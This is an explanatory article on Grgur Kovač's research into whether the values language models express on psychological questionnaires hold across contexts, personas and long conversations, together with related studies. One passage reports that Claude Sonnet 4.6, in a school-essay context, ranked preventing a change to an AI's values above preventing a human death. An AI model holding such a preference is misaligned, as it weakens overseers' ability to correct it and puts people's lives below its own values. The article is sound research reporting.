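# Grgur Kovač's research on how the values language models express change with context

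## Who is Grgur Kovač, and what questions does the research ask?

Grgur Kovač researches the social and cultural side of artificial intelligence, mostly with concepts and methods from psychology. Much of this research concerns large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind chatbots. Kovač is best known for the argument that such a model has no single set of values. When the same questions about what matters in life follow two unrelated pieces of text, a model's answers can differ a good deal. Researchers increasingly assess models with psychological questionnaires written for people, so the argument affects how much they can learn about a model from any one score.

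Grgur Kovač studied computer science at the University of Zagreb and worked on image and text recognition at the company Microblink. In November 2019 Kovač joined the Flowers team in Bordeaux as a research engineer. Flowers is a group at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, and combines AI with cognitive science. Kovač stayed for a doctorate under Pierre-Yves Oudeyer of Inria and Peter Ford Dominey of the French research organisation CNRS, and defended the thesis on 5 November 2025.

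That thesis, *Building, evaluating and understanding socio-cultural AI* (2025), has three parts, each with its own question and its own branch of the human sciences to borrow from:

- What does an artificial system need in order to enter a human culture, that is, to learn from it, improve it and teach it? Kovač turns to developmental psychology here.
- How can researchers characterise the culture that a language model has absorbed? The tools come from social psychology, above all from research on values. A 2023 paper on seemingly irrelevant changes of context and a later study of role-playing models belong to this part.
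- How does a culture change when people and AI systems both contribute to it? Kovač takes the method from the study of cultural evolution and applies it to models that train on the writing of earlier models.

Much of the thesis is about the risk of borrowing tests made for humans. These tests rest on assumptions about humans, and a score can look meaningful even when those assumptions no longer hold. Kovač points to tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else believes. Some researchers claimed that language models had this ability because they passed classic tests for children. Others then made trivial changes to the same tests, and the models' performance dropped sharply.

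### From a lying guide to a school

Kovač started work on the first question in 2021, with Rémy Portelas as joint first author. The work used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Agents of the time mostly practised navigation and moving objects, and any language involved was usually an instruction or a simple question. In *SocialAI 0.1*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021) wanted agents that could deal with other minds. Their main inspiration was the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that higher mental skills appear first between people and only later within the individual. They also took from the psychologist Jerome Bruner the idea that social life follows learnable patterns, such as turn-taking, and from Michael Tomasello the idea that people learn a partner's role by playing their own.

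The test was a small grid world, TalkItOut. An agent stands in a room with four doors and has to speak a passphrase in front of the right one. Two guides tell it which door to use, but one lies. A wizard knows which guide is honest. The agent should ask the wizard, then the honest guide, then walk to the door.

The agent succeeded in 26% of test rooms, no better than a version that received no language. Both had learned to ignore everyone and try a random door, which works a quarter of the time. The team then removed the liar and added an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for encountering varied language. Success rose to 99.6%, compared with 23.6% for an agent that had the same bonus but still faced the liar. So the agent could learn to use what a guide told it, but it failed on the full problem. The exact obstacle is unclear from this comparison, because removing the liar also makes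 the wizard unnecessary, which shortens the conversation as well as removing the need for distrust.

Within months, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021) released a larger benchmark, *SocialAI*. It added more rooms, including one where a scripted character demonstrates a short dance, and required the agent in TalkItOut to greet the wizard politely before asking anything. Kovač then rebuilt the project around the ideas of Tomasello and Bruner, largely in 2022. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) published the result as *The SocialAI school* in *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*.

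Tomasello compares the development of children with that of other great apes. He argues that human culture accumulates because people pass inventions on so reliably that later generations can improve them without rediscovering them. In his account, the skills behind this develop in two steps. At around nine months, infants begin to treat themselves and a partner as a "we" with a shared goal and separate roles. At around three years, the "we" expands to a whole group, which brings norms and conventions. Kovač and colleagues focus on the first step.

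Pointing is the clearest example of what the nine-month step makes possible. A pointing finger has no fixed meaning. If two people are hunting for a ball and one points at a cupboard, the other has to infer that the pointer wants them to think the ball is inside. Fourteen-month-old children can do this. When Tomasello, Tanya Behne and Malinda Carpenter ran an experiment in which an adult hid a toy in one of two boxes and pointed to the right one, the children used the gesture to find the toy.

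Two further concepts, *format* and *scaffolding*, come from Bruner. A format is a regular pattern of interaction with a fixed core and a variable surface. In peek-a-boo, something always vanishes and comes back, but it may be a face or a toy, hidden behind hands or a cloth. Scaffolding is the help an adult gives a child with the parts of a task that are still too hard, and then gradually withdraws.

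Researchers still disagree about whether the abilities on Tomasello's list are unique to humans, and Kovač sets that argument aside. The theory is useful for AI because it ties each ability to a well-defined experiment that an experimenter can rebuild for a machine.

### How the School generates its tests

Every environment in the SocialAI School is a single room on a grid, and the goal is always to reach and eat an apple. The agent sees the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it and the record of the dialogue so far. It can move, operate objects and speak using simple templates. The room usually also contains a scripted "peer" whose help or cooperation the agent needs.

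A *parameter tree* determines what each room contains. The tree alternates between parameter nodes, where the program picks one option, and option nodes, which may open several more parameters that the program must also set. For example, if the program sets the root parameter, the type of environment, to "information seeking", it must then choose which objects the room contains (such as boxes, doors or levers), how the agent must introduce itself (no introduction, eye contact, the words "Help, please", or both), and what sort of cue the peer gives (pointing, naming a colour, "hot" and "cold" feedback, or a demonstration). The program draws a new combination for each episode.

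The tree lets an experimenter train an agent on some combinations and withhold others. It also makes it easy to produce "asocial" versions of a task, which have no peer and no misleading object, so that an agent can learn how a door works without learning anything about people.

### Pointing, swapped roles and scaffolds

For the pointing test, Kovač and colleagues trained an agent on five kinds of object, including boxes and levers. The agent faced two objects at a time, and the peer pointed to the one that would release the apple. The agent also practised on a single door with no peer present, so it had learned everything it needed for the final test, in which the peer pointed to one of two doors. It succeeded 95.2% of the time in training but 45.2% on the doors, no better than guessing, so what it had learned about following the peer's pointing did not transfer to doors. Similar experiments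 with spoken cues had the same result.

The role-reversal experiment copies a study of children and apes. In that study, children who had mastered one role in a two-person task learned the other role faster than beginners did, but apes showed no such advantage. In the grid-world version, one participant pushes a marble across the room (role A) and the other redirects it to a machine that produces apples (role B). Agents practised role B and then had to learn role A.

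An agent that has practised role B has also learned how marbles behave, so it would have an advantage over an untrained agent even if it had learned nothing about its partner's role. The control agents therefore practised alone, with the marble already on the far side. They then learned role A slightly faster than the agents that had worked with a partner. Kovač and colleagues suspect that role B had taught those agents to wait, whereas role A requires pushing the marble at once. Training on both roles of six other cooperative tasks removed the disadvantage but produced no advantage. The results gave no evidence that the agents had learned about their partner's role by practising their own.

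Scaffolding worked better. The task required eye contact, then a spoken request, and then a search guided by "hot" and "cold" feedback. An agent that trained only on this full task never solved it. Agents that first trained on a mixture of easier and harder versions did, and they learned faster when the mixture also included rooms where the peer fetched the apple for them. The scaffolded agents then trained on the same tasks that the team used to test them, so the experiment shows that a well-designed sequence of lessons helped them learn a complicated social routine, but it doesn't show whether they could use it elsewhere.

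Smaller studies in the same project mostly had similar results. Agents could not reliably distinguish cues the peer gave during shared attention from random cues given outside it, and they failed to learn how to use a new object by watching a demonstration. They did partly work out what the peer could see.

### Language models in the same rooms

The School can also present its rooms as text, so the team could use language models as the agent. The models were not trained on the task. Each prompt contained a few example episodes, the last three steps of the current episode and a request for the next action.

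The team compared six models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4. With a single box and no peer, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, found the apple every time. The social version had two boxes, and the peer named the colour of the right one. GPT-4 succeeded in 75% of 20 rooms, and no other model did clearly better than choosing a box at random. When the examples in the prompt showed other objects, and GPT-4 had to apply the peer's hint to boxes for the first time, its success rate fell to 55%.

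These are small numbers. Guessing by coin toss would get 15 or more out of 20 right about 2% of the time, and at least one such lucky score is more likely among six models. Kovač and colleagues call for more detailed experiments before drawing strong conclusions. For the thesis, Kovač repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and gave it instructions that described how the room worked but not how to interpret the peer. Its behaviour was partly consistent with a correct reading of the cue, but a gap in performance remained, and its size depended on the problem.

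The reinforcement-learning results describe standard agents from the early 2020s, and the language-model results describe GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which several generations of stronger models have since replaced, so these results don't show what a model can do at the end of 2026. The method is less dated than the scores. Kovač takes an ability that people carry from one situation to the next almost without noticing, changes the situation, and checks whether the machine's behaviour carries over. The work on values applies the same kind of check to questionnaire answers.

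### Measuring values, and measuring whether they hold

Culture is too broad to score, so for the second question Kovač narrows it to values, relying mainly on social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Schwartz identified ten basic personal values that recur across cultures. People and groups rank these values differently.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement |
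| Openness to change | stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism |
| Conservation | tradition, conformity, security |

Benevolence means care for the people close to oneself, and universalism extends that care to everyone and to nature. Hedonism lies on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. The ten values form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so a person who values power highly tends to give universalism a low priority. Researchers can check a set of answers against this pattern. If the answers do not roughly reproduce it, the questionnaire may not be measuring Schwartz's values.

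Kovač usually uses the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale. One item, in paraphrase, describes somebody who thinks it is important to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents who rate this person as very similar to themselves score higher on power. Kovač also uses Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module (VSM), which measures cultural values, the kind that differ between countries, and the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), which measures personality traits such as extraversion.

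A language model's *expressed values* are scores computed from its answers to the PVQ in one context. The context is everything in the prompt except the question, including instructions, earlier conversation and the format of the text. Calling the values "expressed" does not imply that the model holds them. The instructions often assign the model a *persona*, a fictional or real person to simulate, such as Gandalf.

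Psychologists study how values change by giving the same people the same questionnaire years apart. Kovač compares two contexts instead of two dates, and borrows two of the psychologists' measures. *Rank-order stability* is how well individuals keep their order on a single value, such as whether the personas who score highest on benevolence in one context also score highest in another. *Ipsative stability* is how well one individual's values keep their order, such as whether the persona Gandalf still puts benevolence above achievement and achievement above tradition when the context changes.

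A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Three personas rank 1, 2, 3 on benevolence after a conversation about grammar. After a conversation about jokes they rank 2, 1, 3. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the change in each persona's rank and n is the number of personas. The changes are 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. An unchanged order would give 1, and a complete reversal −1. When Kovač compares models with human studies, the coefficient is a Pearson correlation, which works on the scores themselves and so also reflects how far apart they lie.

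The two measures can give different results. Suppose Gandalf scores 5 on benevolence, 4 on achievement and 2 on tradition, and a change of context lowers *every* persona's benevolence score by two points. The order of the personas on benevolence stays the same, so its rank-order stability is a perfect 1. But Gandalf now scores 3 on benevolence, below his 4 on achievement, so his ipsative stability across the three values is 0.5.

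## Do a model's expressed values change when the context has nothing to do with values?

Researchers who give a large language model (LLM) a psychological questionnaire usually treat the model like a single human participant. They ask the questions, add up the scores and report what the model values. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) call this the "LLM as an individual" metaphor in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* and argue that it misrepresents what an LLM is.

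Kovač and colleagues propose seeing a model as a "superposition of perspectives" instead. A model learns from text by a huge number of people with different values, knowledge and backgrounds. The later training on human ratings, which makes a chatbot more helpful, also draws on many raters who don't all agree. The model can therefore continue a text from many points of view, and the prompt selects one. The researchers define a *perspective* as the context from which a model simulates behaviour. In their view, every question induces some perspective, because even the choice of language affects the values in the answers.

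"Superposition" is a term from quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a combination of several states, and a measurement leaves it in one of them, much as a prompt leaves the model in one perspective. The similarity is limited, because a measurement generally changes the particle, but a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone can start again with a different prompt. A measurement's result is generally random, whereas a model that always gives its most probable answer produces the same result each time for the same prompt. The analogy also can't be used to predict which contexts matter, or how much.

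Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds had already suggested that a chatbot plays a character, and that the context determines which one. Kovač and colleagues consider this close to their own view, but they want a wider term than "character" because a model can also continue texts that have no character behind them, such as a log file written by an automatic process or a large program written by thousands of people.

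### Chess, C++ and heavy metal

The main experiment used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT. The team put questions from the PVQ and the VSM into three sets of contexts, none of which they designed to suggest particular values:

- **Conversation topics.** GPT-4, acting as a human user, exchanged a few messages with GPT-3.5 about chess, a history question, a poem, grammar or a joke. The question then followed as the user's next message.
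- **Text formats.** The question appeared in a chat, a configuration file, Python code, C++ code or LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific documents.
- **Music genres.** The question followed the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article on classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.

The team gave the model one question at a time, without its earlier answers. Models can favour an option because of its place in the list, so the team repeated each questionnaire with the answers in 50 random orders. They always took the answer the model gave the highest probability, which removes the usual randomness in a chatbot's replies.

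Topics and formats each shifted all ten PVQ values and all six VSM values. The music paragraphs shifted every PVQ value except power, and every VSM value except power distance (the acceptance of unequal power) and masculinity (roughly, how distinct a society's gender roles are). These shifts were statistically significant after a correction for testing many values at once. Kovač and colleagues call it the *unexpected perspective shift effect* when a model expresses different values after a change of context that seems unrelated to values.

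Some of the shifts are less unexpected than the name suggests. The model scored higher on tradition after the paragraph on gospel than after the one on heavy metal, and Schwartz's definition of tradition includes religious customs. Scores for indulgence, which is about enjoying life, were higher after the conversation about jokes than after the one about grammar. It is much harder to see why C++ code should raise scores for power and lower those for benevolence, universalism and self-direction compared with a chat.

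### Are the shifts larger than those in people?

Kovač and colleagues compared these shifts with changes in people's values after far more than a change of topic. One study followed 20-year-olds for eight years, another followed children from age ten to twelve, and a third tested Swedish soldiers before and after six months in Afghanistan. The comparison also included two experiments that tried to change people's values with a film or a text.

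Their measure of the size of a shift was Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores in two conditions and s is the spread of scores within the conditions (the pooled standard deviation). The largest human effect was 0.53. The largest effect for GPT-3.5 was 5.86, for the difference in power between the chat and C++ formats.

These two numbers are not really comparable. In the human studies, s measures how much people differ from each other. GPT-3.5 is one model, so the team used the 50 answer orders in place of participants, and s measures how much the scores change when the options are shuffled. If a value shifts by 0.6 points on the six-point scale, the effect size is 6 when s is 0.1, but only 0.6 when s is 1. A model whose scores hardly change with shuffling can therefore have a very large effect size even if its score has moved no further than a person's. Kovač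 and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between answer orders and participants is imperfect, but consider it sound because both serve to make the results robust.

The same substitution weakens the comparison of rank-order stability. People who value benevolence more than most often still do years later. Nothing similar would make one shuffle of the options consistently score higher on benevolence than another, so there is little reason to expect the shuffles to keep their rank order.

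Ipsative stability, which compares the order of values within one profile, is a fairer test because it doesn't divide by the spread. It averaged 0.59 for the young adults over eight years. The results for GPT-3.5 were mixed:

| What changed | Pairs of contexts | Ipsative stability | Pairs below 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation topic | 10 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 4, all involving the joke |
| Text format | 10 | 0.05 to 0.86 | 7, all involving C++ or Python |
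| Music paragraph | 15 | 0.77 to 0.92 | none |

So a paragraph about music changed the order of the model's values less than eight years of early adulthood changed the order of people's. All the changes larger than those in people involved either programming code or a single conversation, and in both cases something other than a change of values could explain the result.

In the joke conversation, GPT-4 stopped playing the human user and wrote that, as an AI chatbot, it had no personal needs. GPT-3.5 read this shortly before a question about what matters to it, so the context was more relevant than its topic suggests. The lowest correlation, 0.05, was between the chat and C++ contexts. It is an average over 50 answer orders, and the median was exactly 0.00. A program might record a zero when the model gives every value the same score, because there is then no order to correlate. If that happened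 often, the C++ format mostly stopped the model from answering the questionnaire properly. That would still be a problem for anyone who relies on the scores, but it would not mean that the model had expressed different priorities.

The team also compared six models across the text formats, and which one had the most stable values depended on the measure. OpenAssistant, an open chatbot, had the smallest average effect size (0.38), and the March version of GPT-3.5 had the largest (1.4). But GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on ipsative stability, at 0.40 against OpenAssistant's 0.37.

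### Changing the values on purpose

If context changes expressed values by accident, a user might also be able to change them deliberately. Kovač and colleagues tested this with instructions such as "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to" certain values. They call a model's response to such instructions its *perspective controllability*. For a target perspective P, they convert all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate

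C(P) = (average score of the target values) − (average score of the other values).

If the team instructs the model to express self-enhancement, and it scores 0.9 on power, 0.8 on achievement and an average of 0.25 on the other eight values, its controllability for this perspective is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. The team repeats this for each of Schwartz's four groups of values and averages the results. A model whose answers don't change with the instructions scores near 0, because each value is a target once and a non-target the rest of the time.

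The March version of GPT-3.5 had the highest PVQ score of the 16 models, 0.68. GPT-4 scored 0.52, and Ada, a small older model from OpenAI, scored about 0. Training to follow instructions seems to matter more than size. LLaMa-65B, a large model from Meta, scored 0.09, but a version that Upstage trained further on instructions scored 0.52. Zephyr, with about a tenth as many parameters, scored 0.55. Cultural values were harder to control, and no model scored above 0.28 on the VSM.

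Of the six models in the stability comparison, the one that best followed instructions to express particular values on the PVQ also had the largest average shift in expressed values when it wasn't asked to change them.

### What can a questionnaire measure?

Kovač and colleagues conclude from the unexpected shifts that a model's score in one context seems to be a poor predictor of the values it would express in another, because models lack the consistency that psychologists take for granted in people. They apply the same conclusion to ordinary AI benchmarks, which also tend to use one format for every question.

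Later work has confirmed that format matters for stronger models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, the models rated job applicants' cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role, which should hardly matter, shifted the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

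Irrelevant context can also change models' answers when the task doesn't involve values. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose pronouns and found that adding a little context that gave no information about the right choice caused large, systematic shifts in their answers. The gender of a pronoun for an unrelated person became one of the best predictors of the model's choice.

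The strongest evidence on the other side concerns consistency within a single context. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) built directly on Kovač's result in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* They gave six models a newer version of the PVQ, with 57 items and 19 values, and had each model answer all the items in one session. They checked whether the values formed Schwartz's circle, comparing them with data from 53,472 people. With no instructions beyond the questionnaire, the fit was poor. Google's Gemini Pro had a distance of 0.87 from the human pattern, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance fell to 0.11 when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws.

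Although the prompt named only one value, neighbouring values on the circle also scored high, and opposite values scored low. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model can produce a population of individuals who each have a coherent set of values, but is not itself such an individual. This agrees with Kovač's metaphor and adds that at least some of the perspectives are internally coherent.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, may seem to disagree more directly. They tested 18 models and found that personality scores could be reliable and valid (meaning that the questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure), especially for larger models with instruction training. Among other things, they checked whether two tests of the same trait, such as extraversion, gave matching results across 1,250 variations of the prompt. Every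 prompt included a short description of a person, such as somebody who likes to remodel homes, and both tests used the same descriptions.

This check works only if the scores change with context. If every description produced the same extraversion score, the two tests would have no variation to agree on. The result therefore supports using questionnaires to measure the personality a model expresses under a particular description, but not to measure one personality that it keeps under all of them. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, likewise limits the finding to some models under specific prompts.

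### Choices instead of ratings

A more serious challenge to Kovač's view comes from studies that replace rating scales with choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of *utilities*, numbers for how much a model values each outcome, that could explain the choices. In their statistical model the probability of choosing x over y is

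P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is its uncertainty, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fit this description better. They seldom preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and for the largest models the probability of such a cycle was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense. Their results also held under translation, rewording and the addition of unrelated text. The last of these tests is similar to what Kovač did with the music paragraphs.

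But the form of the choice can also create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking when they asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The ranking could still be real, because the model may have learned to give the neutral answer to sensitive questions while still leaning one way when it has to choose. But a researcher could report either equality or a hierarchy, depending on whether the scale includes a neutral option.

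In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such utilities also stay the same when the task changes. They used 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were given the same choices either with no stated task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. These contexts are closer to how people use models than a paragraph about jazz is, but they are also less irrelevant, since a writer may reasonably adapt to an audience.

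The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, partly because the list included extremes such as nuclear war, which any sensible ranking would put near the bottom. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The "exchange rate" between two outcomes, meaning how much of one is worth a given amount of the other, was typically about 2.5 times as high in the context with the highest estimate as in the one with the lowest. Some of that gap must be noise, because the highest of five estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect.

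One of the changes matters for safety. As part of a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts, so an evaluator who used only the news article would have missed this.

Random variation is considerable, but it can't explain results like these. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to over half the items in an emoji-prediction task when researchers repeated the same prompt five times. Trhlik and colleagues therefore compared their contexts with simpler changes, using one model's preferences between countries. Rewording the question made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, changing the randomness setting in 5%, and changing the task in 37%. There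 is also little sign that more capable models are immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

### Can a model have a default and still depend on context?

Several studies find that models return to similar values whatever the prompt. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked ten models 63 questions from value surveys in eleven languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers, and the instruction brought them closer to those of people in that country. Yet all the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They also gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but expressed progressive views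 on some, such as social tolerance.

Similarly, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, finds that models tend to favour universalism and benevolence over power and achievement. It adds that the values models express in questionnaires often differ from those in their open-ended responses, so this tendency may partly reflect how they answer questionnaires.

A model's defaults also vary with the subject. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors from five countries and for metaphors with no country named. For death, the metaphors with no country named were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For family, there was no such difference. For success, the metaphors with no country named were closer to the Japanese ones than to the American ones.

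A model can consistently favor some values over others and still express each one more or less strongly depending on the context. Suppose a model scores 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2 on benevolence in three contexts, and 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 on power. Benevolence scores higher than power in all three, so the model has a default order for these two values. But the gap between them falls from 3.0 points to 1.4, and a third value with a steady score of 4.4 would overtake benevolence in the last context. Trhlik and colleagues' results look much like this on a larger scale.

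How far a score generalises depends on how the context changes, and researchers have to measure that for each kind of change. Kovač's claim that a score in one context is little guide to scores in others is therefore too strong as a general rule. Even in the 2023 experiment, the order of values after one music paragraph was a good guide to the order after another, although the order in chat was a poor guide to the order in C++.

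Asking the question with no context doesn't avoid the problem. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question produced the second least typical ranking of outcomes, after the Reddit post. In their comparison of countries, it also moved all five models towards richer countries, relative to each model's own average. Averaging a model's scores over many contexts, and reporting how widely they vary, would give a better estimate of its default.

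## Can a model keep the values of a role it is playing?

The 2023 experiments on unrelated contexts tested a model that had no role, but many users assign one. Social scientists ask models to stand in for survey respondents, and trainee teachers practise on simulated students. In such uses, some changes in expressed values are intended. A model should score higher on benevolence when playing Gandalf than when playing Sauron, but its score as Gandalf shouldn't depend on whether it has just been playing chess.

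In *Stick to your Role!* (*PLOS ONE*, 2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues tested how well 21 language models meet both requirements.

### Sixty characters and five conversations

The procedure for one persona and one topic has five steps:

1. The team instructs the model to be the persona, for example Gandalf from Tolkien's books.
2. A second copy of the same model plays a human who is using a chatbot. The team tells it which persona the chatbot is pretending to be.
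3. The team writes this "human's" first message, which sets the topic. It asks for a joke, a shared poem, a grammar check or the significance of the Battle of Hastings, or it opens a game of chess.
4. The two copies exchange three messages.
5. The team asks one question from the PVQ, the values questionnaire, as the human's next message. It does this for all 40 questions, each time returning to the same conversation without the earlier answers, so that no answer can influence another.

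The team did this for 60 Tolkien characters and for 50 real people, from Mother Teresa to Joseph Stalin. With five topics and five random seeds, the Tolkien characters alone required 60,000 answers from each model. The team then calculated rank-order stability, which is high when the personas rank in a similar order on a value from one topic to the next.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are out of date. The instruction-trained version of Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, scored highest, at 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B, from Alibaba, scored 0.24 and 0.46. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.20 and 0.15 for the Tolkien characters, and the LLaMa-2 and Phi families did worse than the others in both populations.

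The team also tested the models without a persona, using ipsative stability, which measures whether one individual's values keep the same order. Mixtral scored 0.84 and Qwen-72B scored 0.73, so both were fairly consistent in this setting, although they had trouble keeping dozens of characters distinct when role-playing.

### Why the human comparison counts in only one direction

For comparison, Kovač and colleagues again used two of the human studies from their 2023 paper. Rank-order stability was 0.57 for children between 10 and 12 and 0.66 for young adults between 20 and 28. Every model scored lower than both groups when it simulated personas.

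The comparison unfairly favours the models. The people had grown up for two or eight years, while for the models only the topic of a short conversation had changed. The people were also at an age when values are still developing, whereas Gandalf's character has been settled for decades. Finally, the values of a population containing both Gandalf and Sauron should be very spread out, which helps the models because small shifts rarely change the order of individuals who are far apart.

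Because the models' test is easier than the one people took, a model that scores below the human figure is less stable than people are. A model may score above it for that reason alone, so Kovač and colleagues draw no conclusion from high scores such as Mixtral's 0.84 without a persona, which is above the human ipsative figures of 0.66 and 0.59.

### Would a benevolent character give more to a beggar?

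A questionnaire only records what a persona says it values, so Kovač and colleagues wrote three tasks in which the persona has to make a choice. They then measured whether the personas' ranking stayed stable across the same five topics.

| Task | Choice | Best rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | How much time to give to religious practice in a schedule | 0.68 (Qwen-72B) |
| Donation | How many of ten coins to give a beggar | 0.31 (Mixtral) |
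| Stealing | Whether to keep a lost bag, leave it with the bartender or take it to its owner | 0.16 (GPT-3.5) |

The religion task used the real people, who include two popes and the Dalai Lama, so some of the answers are easy to guess. The other two tasks used the Tolkien characters. The model families that were most stable on the questionnaire were mostly also the most stable on these tasks, although the differences between families nearly disappeared on the stealing task.

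The team then checked whether personas who scored higher on benevolence also gave more coins. In the more stable models, they gave more, while personas who scored higher on power gave fewer. But the link was weak. For Mixtral, the correlation between benevolence and donations was below 0.3, so benevolence scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in donations.

Part of the reason may be that both measurements were so unstable. Two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if the things they measure are closely linked. A standard formula in psychology puts the ceiling at about

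√(stability of measure 1 × stability of measure 2).

With Mixtral's averages of 0.43 for values and 0.31 for donations, this gives about 0.37. This rough estimate suggests that the weak correlation doesn't show a large gap between the values a persona states and the choices it makes. The correlation does show that the questionnaire predicted those choices poorly. The choices were also only answers to questions about an imaginary situation, not the actions of a model that controls real money.

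### A harder test and newer models

The Flowers team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* applies the method to newer models and makes the test harder. In the original study, all personas discussed the same topic at any one time, so rank-order stability missed any shift that affected them all equally. On the leaderboard, most comparisons give each persona a different topic. Elvis might discuss a joke while Joan of Arc discusses something else, so a shift caused by the joke can change Elvis's rank relative to Joan of Arc's. Some conversations start from Reddit posts and are thousands of words long. When the topic is chess or grammar, the other copy of the model plays a random persona instead of an ordinary user.

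Of the 31 models the Flowers team listed in August 2026, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B each had a rank-order stability of about 0.81. Mixtral, which came first in the original study, scored 0.28. Larger models did not always score higher. Qwen3-4B scored 0.66, while Microsoft's phi-4, which has over three times as many parameters, scored 0.10. Kovač notes in the thesis that models did better when the prompt had them reason step by step before answering.

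The best scores are now above both human figures, but this doesn't show that the models are as stable as people, for the same reason as before. The leaderboard includes only models with downloadable weights, the newest from spring 2025. It has no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

The team also added tests of validity, which the original study lacked. A score can be stable without measuring a value. Suppose power is scored from two questions, one about being rich and one about being in charge, and the personas who care most about being rich always care least about being in charge. The personas could keep the same order on power in every conversation, even though the two questions don't measure the same thing.

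The main check is confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers to different questions correlate as the theory predicts. It produces three measures of fit. A fourth measure, stress, shows how well the questions can be arranged in Schwartz's circle of values.

| Measure | Usual standard | Best model | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (CFI) | above 0.90 | 0.845 | 0.467 |
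| Standardised residual (SRMR) | below 0.08 | 0.100 | 0.522 |
| Approximation error (RMSEA) | below 0.08 | 0.148 | 0.497 |
| Stress | 0.1 is fair, 0.2 is poor | 0.151 | 0.247 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the best result on the first three measures but misses the standard on all three. Kovač suggests this may be because models still have room to improve in how they express values, or because a theory about humans has a fundamental limit when applied to models.

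Rozen and colleagues found a close fit to Schwartz's circle, which gives some support to the first explanation. But their models answered the whole questionnaire in one session, so they could make later answers match earlier ones. The leaderboard's design prevents this. The number of personas could also be a problem, because fifty is a small sample for factor analysis and small samples tend to make the fit look worse than it is.

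### Personas fade in long conversations

Kovač and colleagues also let Mixtral and its copy talk for longer than three messages. The rank-order stability of the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 35, then hardly changed up to 43. But ipsative stability stayed high.

An example with invented numbers shows how this combination can happen. After a short conversation, Gandalf scores 5.5 on benevolence and 2 on power, and Sauron scores 1.5 and 6. After a long one, both score about 5 on benevolence and 3 on power, whatever the topic was. Each character's values are in the same order after a conversation about chess as after one about jokes, so ipsative stability is high. But the two characters' scores are so similar that tiny variations determine which one ranks higher, so rank-order stability is low.

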